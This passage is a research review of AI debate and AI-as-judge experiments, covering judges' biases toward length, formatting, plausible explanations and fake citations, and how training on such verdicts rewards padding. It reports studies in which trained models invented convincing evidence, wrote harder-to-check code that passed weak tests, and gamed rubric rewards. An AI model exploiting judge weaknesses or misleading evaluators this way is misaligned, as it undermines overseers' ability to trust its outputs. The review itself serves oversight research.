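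Michael and colleagues had more success when judges could keep a debate going. Most of their debaters belonged to a university debating team. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of certified quotations from the story. Judges were more accurate in the debates than in the consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter, because judges needed fewer rounds to decide.

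The team also looked for the causes of the roughly 25 wrong verdicts in debates. In 46% of them the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. Rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge in only 8%, or about two debates. This suggests that form mattered little, but the researchers had to infer the causes from transcripts and feedback. Judges who don't notice padding are unlikely to mention it, and the character limit had removed the easiest way to pad.

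When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and was bad at arguing for wrong answers, so judges often recognized that those answers were wrong even without an opposing debater.

AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The questions were again about stories that only the debaters could read, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words per speech and each consultant to 300, partly to equalise the amount of information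 and partly because their AI judges favoured longer arguments.

In a further test with AI judges, the team had a model write several versions of each speech, sometimes 16 or more, and used the one that another model found most persuasive. Judges became more accurate when debaters' speeches were selected this way and less accurate when consultants' speeches were. The persuasive debaters had become better at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. But the word limit kept them from winning by writing more, so the result gives little evidence about what would happen without it.

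Kenton and colleagues used AI judges as stand-ins for people on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It clearly beat having judges answer the question themselves only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Results were mixed on the other tasks, with at best a small gain. The usual ten-point lead over consultancy may overstate the benefit of debate, because a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half of the time is a poor adviser.

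*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison, in which one model proposes its own answer to a coding or logic problem and a critic may agree or disagree. With AI judges, adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, cutting the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 points and leaving the share of right answers they rejected about the same. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Even an objection containing the decisive fact can fail to help if the judge doesn't check it.

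Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges in this experiment, so a single critique supplied most of the benefit. Further turns may help more when the judge is weak. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained debaters on the verdicts of AI judges, adding a rebuttal made a weakened judge nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without one.

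### When judges already have opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19 because people are more likely to have views on them than on the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and 34 who were sceptical of it. These judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o, each lasting three rounds.

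Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over the consultancies. Most of debate's advantage came from judges who accepted the consensus, who were 71% accurate after debates and 56% accurate after consultancies. Sceptics were 69% accurate after debates and 64% after consultancies, a difference that chance could explain.

Judges sided with an unopposed consultant in about 84% of the sessions in which the consultant was right, but also in about 63% of those in which the consultant was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a criterion of about −0.7, meaning that judges were biased toward agreeing with the consultant. With the same d′ and no bias, they would have been right about 63% of the time instead of 60%. Judges were right 70% of the time with debate, so debate seems to have helped them tell true claims from false ones, as well as stopping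 them from trusting the only speaker they heard.

A newer paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and asked judges about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancies.

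The 16-point gain is statistically significant but probably overstates the value of debate, because the debate group happened to start well below the accuracy of random guessing. The percentages correspond to 92 judges in debates and 80 in consultancies. With groups of that size, chance could explain both the 9-point difference in their final accuracy and the debate group's lead over random guessing.

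| Experiment | Subject | Limit on debaters | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Unread stories | 750 characters a turn | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Unread stories | 150 words a turn | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | Three rounds | 70% | 60% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | Science and technology | 100 words a turn, three turns | 58% | 49% |

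The gap is close to ten points in all four rows, though overall accuracy varies widely. Three of the four experiments limited the length of each speech. They are good evidence that an opponent helps when both sides have the same space, but they could not test what happens when one side writes twice as much. Their results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, since debate can improve verdicts on average even if padded speeches still win some debates they should lose.

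Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy in some of these experiments than in others. Khan and colleagues found that judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 94% of the time. In the newer experiment, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the sample. But the most confident judges of the detective debates were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the altered side. Counting only confident verdicts would therefore not reliably remove the influence of form.

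### Speaking first and speaking last

Judges may also respond to the order of the speeches, which is unrelated to their content. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's latest argument before replying. In a simultaneous debate, both write at once and see each other's arguments only in the next round.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. Four language models debated one another in speeches of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged them. In sequential debates, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. The second speaker has one more chance to attack, and nobody can answer the final speech. These questions have no agreed right answers, so the experiment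 could not measure whether favouring the second speaker made the judge less accurate.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite with human judges, who were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates the figures were 75% and 32%. The difference between human and AI judges may explain the reversal, but so may the debate format. In the detective debates, the second speaker had the last word but no extra information, because each side rebutted a planned version of the other's case.

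Story difficulty could also explain the human result, because each story had a fixed speaking order. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the first two stories were easier, the judges would show the same pattern even if order had no effect. Votes from readers of the full stories on the website 5-Minute Mystery help check this. The table counts only guilty votes for the two suspects in each debate, and the last column covers the judges who explained their verdicts.

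| Story | Side that spoke first accused | Readers' votes for the culprit | Debate judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | The culprit | 84% | 72% |
| Leprechaun's trophy | The innocent suspect | 86% | 51% |
| Diamond necklace | The culprit | 53% | 66% |
| Missing briefcase | The innocent suspect | 58% | 29% |

The quarterback and trophy stories were about equally easy for readers, and the necklace and briefcase stories were about equally hard. Within each pair, judges did much better when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first. So difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. But four stories are too few to be sure, and some of the AI-written speeches may have been better than others.

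The effect of speaking first, if it is real, is at least as large as that of the alterations. Across all the detective debates, about 61% of judges chose the first speaker's side, 11 points more than an even split. Khan and colleagues, whose debaters wrote simultaneously, found that human judges had little preference for either position. Order is also easier to deal with than padding, because the organisers decide who speaks first but not how the debaters write.

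## How AI judges respond to length and plausible explanation

Developers now use language models for many judgments that people used to make, such as ranking the answers of rival models, scoring systems on benchmarks, and supplying preferences for training reward models. Language models also stand in for human judges in debate experiments such as those of Kenton and colleagues. An AI judge doesn't get bored or skim, so one might expect padding to sway it less than it sways a tired human rater.

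Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), trace research on AI judges' biases back to 2023. That year, Zheng and colleagues described several of these biases in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and Saito and colleagues reported in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that AI judges favour longer answers more than people do. Tests of later models have had more mixed results.

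### Padded answers and shortened ones

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models available in mid-2025 as judges. Each judge saw two answers to the same question and chose one or called a tie. For 50 of the pairs, a language model had written a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178, that was meant to add elaboration but no new facts. Soumik subtracted the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the shorter answer from the share in which it preferred the longer one.

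A judge that always picks the longer answer would score +1, and one that ignores length would score about zero. A negative score could come from a judge that penalises wasted words or from one that prefers short answers regardless of what they leave out. To distinguish them, Soumik made 25 more pairs by taking thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cutting each to about 40% of its length. The longer answer in these pairs is more complete, so a judge that simply prefers short answers will choose wrongly. This test isn't enough by itself either, because a judge that simply prefers long answers will pass it.

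| Judge | Preference for the longer answer (−1 to 1) | Chose the full answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

With 50 pairs, the scores in the middle column have a margin of error of up to about 0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably did. Claude's lean towards shorter answers may be chance, and its perfect result on the cut answers makes a general preference for brevity unlikely. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored by actual length, so the middle column measures a preference for length rather than purely for padding.

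Asking for more careful judging did not remove the preference for length. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. With a longer prompt that also asked them to score each answer on five criteria, four of the five judges favoured length more than they had at the start. Two of the criteria were completeness and depth of reasoning, and a longer answer can easily look better on both.

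Yet step-by-step reasoning made some judges more accurate. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, it raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. A judge can therefore become harder to mislead with one kind of superficial appeal while becoming more responsive to length.

More capable judges seem to be less easily swayed, at least by crude padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a test that added the same harmless filler text to answers. The measured bias towards padded answers was 0.547 for a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Real padding can be harder to spot than a fixed string of filler, so the test may overstate how well the stronger judges resist it.

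### Judges that mark padding down

The most recent models may have the opposite bias. Lukassen and colleagues gave seven language models 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two answers that reached the right result, one more clearly than the other, and asked them to pick the better answer. They then padded one of the two answers with redundant sentences and checked whether the verdict changed more often than when they sent the original prompt again. They instructed every judge not to let length influence its evaluation.

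GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of two older models in the comparison, favored padded answers. All five models from 2026 penalized padding and too often rejected the clearer answer when it was the padded one. With judges like these five, a dishonest debater gains nothing by padding, and an honest debater who writes too much may lose a debate they should win.

But some of these changed verdicts may have been correct, because the two answers differed only in clarity and coherence, and redundant sentences make an answer less clear. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may have changed more than the intended property. For example, one padded answer about the price of a pen used slang and called the reader "dude", which a judge could reasonably dislike regardless of the answer's length.

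The experiment also reveals a weakness in earlier tests. CALM, the benchmark that Lukassen and colleagues adapted, padded only the worse answer. A judge biased against padding then keeps choosing the better answer and looks unbiased. The side-by-side test of brain talk had a similar weakness. Researchers can avoid it by adding the feature being tested to each side in turn.

### Explanations that fit the answer

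Unlike padding, which repeats what an answer already contains, an explanation gives a reason to believe the answer, and that reason may be wrong. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an answer comes with an explanation and the judge could check it against a picture.

They used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models see things that aren't there. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, had answered 84 of them correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen AI judges saw the picture, the question and the answer, then rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The researchers kept the answer fixed and changed only the text that came with it:

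- A plain explanation gave ordinary reasons for the answer in 80 to 100 words.
- A reasoning trace was the step-by-step thinking that GPT-5.4 mini had written while answering.
- A persuasive explanation used one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or expert endorsement.
- An empty explanation had the tone of an analysis but no content specific to the question.
- A mismatched explanation came from a different question in the same field.

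The table gives averages over the 14 judges. The last two columns show the change from the first row.

| Text with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% | – | – |
| Plain explanation | 70.3% | 87.4% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning trace | 71.4% | 88.3% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive explanation | 70.1% | 87.4% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
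| Empty explanation | 54.5% | 74.9% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched explanation | 25.5% | 46.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Plain explanations lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, about as much as deliberate persuasion did (12.5 points). They also raised the acceptance rate for right answers, so the judges became more lenient with both. The changes in discriminability, or how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones, are small and could be due to chance, but the margins of error also allow a real gain or loss of about 0.2.

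The fall in accuracy, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, was small only because right and wrong answers were almost equally common. If nine answers in ten were wrong, as they might be when a model attempts very hard problems, plain explanations would lower accuracy from about 46% to 35% at the same acceptance rates. If nine in ten were right, the explanations would raise accuracy from about 73% to 82%. Someone who tested a judge on easy questions could conclude that explanations help, then use the judge on hard questions, where explanations lower its accuracy.

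Adding a plausible explanation led judges to accept between 36% and 39% of even the wrong answers they had called definitely incorrect without one. Persuasive explanations also misled judges on 70 easier questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time themselves. On these questions, the explanations lowered the judges' rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

Judges varied widely around this average. For the eight open-source models, the rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by about 20 points with every kind of plausible explanation. The rate fell by between 4 and 13 points for four of the six commercial models, but the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with an explanation than without one. On a separate set of questions about everyday scenes, however, GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse with an explanation.

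### Why length alone is a poor explanation

The empty explanation slightly lowered the AI judges' acceptance, even though it ran to about 75 words, not much shorter than the real explanations. This suggests that the judges were not simply rewarding length. The empty explanation was also the hardest text to read, with phrases about "cross-referencing" features and the "spatial arrangement" of regions. It is the closest the experiment came to testing jargon, which did not raise acceptance. The judges responded to text that gave reasons for the particular answer.

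The comparison isn't perfect. The empty text ended with the statement that a conclusion could be drawn with "moderate confidence", which may have made the judges doubt an answer they would otherwise have accepted. It also never named the answer. A padded argument in a debate names its conclusion, usually many times, so an empty text that repeated the answer might have persuaded the judges more often.

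Cai and colleagues' result does not contradict Soumik's, because the tasks were different. Soumik's judges compared two answers with much the same content, so length was one of the few differences they could use to choose. Cai and colleagues' judges rated one answer at a time and could check it against a picture. Length may therefore matter most when a judge has to choose between answers that seem equally good.

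Persuasive language added no measurable effect either. Three language models rated how much of it each of the 41 techniques produced, and these ratings did not correlate with how much the technique lowered the rejection of wrong answers. Threats lowered it by 15.2 points and dense information by 14.4. A filter that looks for flattery or threats would miss plain explanations, which lowered rejection about as much.

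How the explanation is presented to the judge also matters. When Cai and colleagues merged the explanation and answer into a single response for six open-source judges, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when the two were separate. Ordinary chatbots usually give the explanation and answer together.

### What a warning to the judge can do

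Cai and colleagues tried to protect ten of the judges from persuasive explanations by adding a sentence to their instructions. These judges accepted about 60% of wrong answers without explanations and 76% with persuasive ones. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers lowered this to 70%, and telling them to work out their own answer first lowered it to about 73%. Warning them that the explanation might bias them, or that it might be persuasive, left the figure at about 75%, and asking them to summarise the explanation first did not help.

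The conservative instruction works mainly by making judges stricter. It also lowered the acceptance of right answers, from 89% to 86%, and d′ calculated from the average acceptance rates is about 0.5 with or without it. The instruction is useful when a judge is too lenient, as most of these were, but it won't help the judge find errors. The benefit also varied between judges. Gemma 3-12B's acceptance of wrong answers fell from 74% to 52%, while InternVL3.5-8B's rose slightly.

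Having judges work out the answer first deserves a better test, because the prompt still told them to output only their verdict and the researchers had set the commercial models to think as little as possible. A judge with room to write out its own solution before reading the explanation might do much better.

### When the judge can read the reasoning

Showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer could help it find mistakes. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the model's reasoning. One test used 500 factual questions, of which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had answered only 23% correctly. The acceptance rates and d′ values below are derived from the paper's published results.

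| Judge | Material seen | Wrong accepted | Right accepted | Verdicts correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Answer only | 50% | 84% | 58% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer and reasoning | 86% | 96% | 33% | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Answer only | 45% | 91% | 63% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Answer and reasoning | 23% | 75% | 76% | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answer only | 29% | 91% | 76% | 1.9 |
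| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answer and reasoning | 8% | 56% | 84% | 1.6 |

The weak judge, which was reading its own reasoning, accepted nearly everything. The two stronger judges became more accurate, but their d′ fell slightly. They had become stricter, which raises accuracy when three quarters of the answers are wrong. The drops in d′ may be due to chance, since the sample had only 116 right answers. Tu and colleagues interpret the stronger judges' results as a sign that such models can use reasoning as evidence, but there is no sign that reading it helped these judges tell right answers from wrong ones. On a second set of questions, which required combining several facts, GPT-4o also became stricter and its accuracy hardly changed.

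Every judge also became more likely to accept wrong answers when a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the reasoning. This supports the concern behind the argument's second premise, that judges are easiest to sway when they assess a system at least as capable as themselves. A strong judge may see through a weak model's reasoning but still accept a mistake from a model as capable as itself.

Tu and colleagues also inserted statements into the reasoning. True but irrelevant facts made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, and false statements had a larger effect. People in the neuroscience experiments often did the opposite and gave an explanation credit for an irrelevant remark about the brain. But those remarks sounded related to the finding, while the inserted facts interrupted the reasoning. An AI judge might be more generous to irrelevant material that sounds related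 to the argument.

### Citations and worked solutions

A fake citation can also make an AI judge less likely to choose an answer. Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo invent sources for answers, such as a book, a web page or a remark by a famous person. They tested the effect on the seven language models and on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. A typical decision model chose the better answer 66% of the time when neither answer had a citation, 81% when the worse answer had a fake one, and 41% when the better answer did. The newer language models also chose the better answer less often when it had a fake citation.

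The CALM benchmark had described the opposite tendency, with judges trusting citations. The newer judges may be right to distrust the citations in this experiment. One, for example, has Nelson Mandela commenting on a question about the last step in a young bird's development. Because every citation was invented, the experiment cannot show whether judges would also penalise a genuine source, or whether they would believe a fake one that a capable debater had chosen more carefully.

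A decision model's confidence only partly protected its verdicts from changing. In most of the tests, a model changed 30% of the verdicts it had given less than 60% probability, and only 3% of those it had given more than 90%. But adding a citation to the better answer could overturn even confident verdicts. So could giving the better answer an emotional tone, which lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

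Text that looks like a mathematical solution is a particular concern, because its form suggests that someone has checked each step. Tu and colleagues had judges assess Qwen3-8B's answers to school mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B had answered 94% of the problems correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94%. When Qwen3-8B was itself the judge, seeing the solutions raised its share of correct verdicts from 75% to 95%, but it also accepted 87% of the roughly 30 wrong answers, up from 40% without the solutions.

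Grading a proof is harder than checking such an answer. The statement to be proved is often known to be true, so the grader cannot reject a bad proof by noticing a wrong conclusion and has to find the faulty step. In one of their tests, Lukassen and colleagues likewise used answers whose final result was still correct but whose reasoning had become nonsense. The probability that the decision models gave to such an answer typically fell by 0.83. However, the nonsense was easy to spot. One solution divided a price by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. Rejecting that solution is weak evidence that the same judge would find one plausible false step among two hundred.

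### AI judges beside human judges

Few of these experiments gave people and AI judges the same task. Soumik did, using 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and bold type. Two people, one of them Soumik, preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests their choices were close to arbitrary.

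In the full set of 50 pairs, most of the AI judges favored formatting more in mathematics, coding and factual questions than in creative writing. Part of this preference could be reasonable, because headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to use. But four of the five judges had a stronger preference for formatting than for length, and formatting takes a debater even less effort than padding.

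The comparison with people is much less exact for length. Liu and colleagues note that earlier research found a preference for longer responses in both people and language models. If we ignore ties, the scores of the three models that favoured length in Soumik's test correspond to shifts of between 12 and 22 points, compared with an uncertain 11 points for the people who judged the verbose detective debates. That doesn't show that AI judges are more easily swayed, because judges in Soumik's test had little except length to base a decision on, while judges of the detective debates also had clues. The newest models also seem to dislike padding.

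Comparisons of this kind can go out of date quickly, as the effect of answer order shows. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the two answers changed 37% and 21% of the verdicts of the two older models they tested, beyond what repetition alone would change. For the language models from 2026, it changed at most 6%. All eight decision models still had a clear position bias, although five of them are adapted from ordinary language models. A developer who switches to a cheaper kind of judge may therefore reintroduce a bias that newer language models largely lack.

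An AI judge that resisted surface features could still be bad at assessing research, which many oversight plans would have it do. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had judges pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model they tested agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The model was close to guessing, like the people who judged the detective debates, so even a small preference for length or formatting could determine many of its verdicts.

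## What training on these verdicts rewards

A judge who slightly prefers longer answers will get some extra verdicts wrong. Training on that judge's verdicts can do more damage, because a model that learns from thousands of them may start to write long answers to everything.

### From a small preference to a habit

The reward model in RLHF usually assumes that a judge's choice between answers A and B depends on the gap between their scores, R:

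P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Suppose judges compare equally good answers, one of which is 100 words longer, and pick the longer one 55% of the time. To fit these choices, the reward model has to score the longer answer about 0.2 points higher. If each further 100 words has the same effect, the reward is:

reward = quality + 0.2 × length in hundreds of words

The judges picked the shorter answer 45% of the time, but this reward model always scores the longer one higher. Padding can even outweigh a difference in quality. If 70% of judges would prefer one answer to another of equal length, the better answer scores about 0.85 points higher for quality, and the worse answer can make that up with about 420 extra words.

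Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves too far from the starting model. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, normally set the strength of this penalty to 0.04. If the starting model writes the long and the short answer equally often, the best trade-off between reward and penalty favours the long one by e^(0.2/0.04), or about 150 to 1, so a 55% preference among judges would lead the model to choose the long answer about 99% of the time. With a penalty three times as strong, which they also tried, it would still do so 84% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this ideal trade-off, so these figures show only how strong the pressure can be.

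The model will learn to write longer arguments whenever that raises the reward more than the same amount of training spent on better reasoning. Suppose that training could either improve its reasoning enough to add 0.1 points to the reward, or teach it to write another 100 words, which adds 0.2. The model will learn to write more, even if the judges care far more about quality than length. It can always pad its argument, even on a very hard question where it may be unable to improve its reasoning.

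Tricks that please a judge may also be easier to learn than the subject. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models trained on an AI judge's verdicts scored nearly as well on new mathematics problems as on the ones they had practised. The gap between practised and new problems was much larger for models trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who ran the experiment, suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

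### What early experiments found

Singhal and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-7B, on three sets of preferences. They sorted its answers into narrow length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Any remaining gain in reward came from longer answers. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on closeness to a target length.

| Training data | Average length before and after (tokens) | Reward gain not due to length | Preferred to starting model, normal training | Preferred to starting model, length-only reward |
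|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

In all three datasets, the preferred answer was the longer one only slightly more often than not. But the reward models' scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72, so much of the amplification of this preference for length happened before the language model began training.

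The last two columns come from AI evaluators, which may themselves favour length, but length can't fully explain their ratings. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the evaluators rated these answers lower than those of the model trained for length, even though they were longer on two of the datasets. Some of the text that training added was probably useful description.

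In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people accept more wrong answers from models after such training, which the experiments above did not test. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They ran the question-answering experiment twice, once with a reward model that had learned from judgements of similar questions and once with one that had learned from general chatbot preferences. The programming model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people would check the code. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

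| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Verdicts wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' answers after training, but the models' correctness barely changed. If we treat correctness as constant, the programming figures imply that people approved about 14 more wrong programs per hundred and no more right ones. In the first reading experiment, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones. Judges who had only become more lenient would have approved more right answers too, so training seems to have made it harder for them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

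Length may have had little to do with how the models misled people. After training, the reading-comprehension model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied more on their own simple tests, which its wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

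### What newer training methods reward

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training against a reward model still doubled the length of answers from a newer model, Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. But when the researchers rescaled the reward based on each answer's length relative to other answers to the same question, the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8 and its answers stayed almost the same length.

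A crude length penalty can also reward a bad answer simply for being short. The method in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) gives a brevity bonus only to answers that are better than the average attempt at the same question.

Removing the reward for length may also create other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the model's answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The model may have sounded more confident partly because it cut caveats to shorten its answers. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence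 to show that it had removed a bias without creating another problem.

Some developers now score answers against a checklist, or rubric, written for each question. This should make the reward harder to exploit, because an AI judge has to check specific items instead of giving an overall impression. But a checklist can also reward quantity. Suppose the checklist for the rice question has ten equally weighted items, nine about storage and cooking and one about whether the rice is safe. An answer that covers the nine and then wrongly says the rice is safe scores 90%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness, where a model that misses the main point makes up the lost points by adding unrequested material.

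Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they used checklists to train a model on medical questions. Three leading AI models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the checklists, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the checklists rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out.

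The trained model's answers were much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Newer AI judges tend to penalize padding, so their preference for the original answers may partly reflect a bias against long answers. A judge with that bias might also rate long answers lower on everything else.

The quality of the judge also mattered. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items that a weaker AI judge newly marked as satisfied when it checked the medical answers during training. The share of these items that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65%. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

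### Facts that persuade, and whether they are true

The largest test of what makes AI systems persuasive also found an advantage for making more factual claims, rather than for using more words. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured participants' agreement in percentage points before and after, and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

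The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or appeals to moral values. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, then assessed 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them accurate, but the share fell when models concentrated on facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims accurate with the fact-based strategy and 78% with the others. For GPT-4.5, the corresponding shares were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another.

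One part of the project comes close to training on verdicts. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds. For each turn, they had open-source models write at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made the models 2.3 points more persuasive. The models also made about one more claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

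The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The loss of accuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims. Rewarding persuasion may therefore not reward false claims specifically, but still let them increase because nobody checks them.

Not all newer models benefit from this strategy. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same kind of fact-based instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall advantage. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17 to 20 percentage points but lowered GPT-5's from 20 to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive, though the researchers did not randomize how many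 each contained.

These experiments concern political opinions, so they can't show how often people reached a wrong verdict. More claims also usually mean more words. In the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. Nobody argued the other side in these experiments, but in a debate, an opponent would have six or seven false claims to attack. Under the rule Irving and colleagues proposed, exposing one would be enough to win, provided the judge followed the rule.

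### When the opponent also trains

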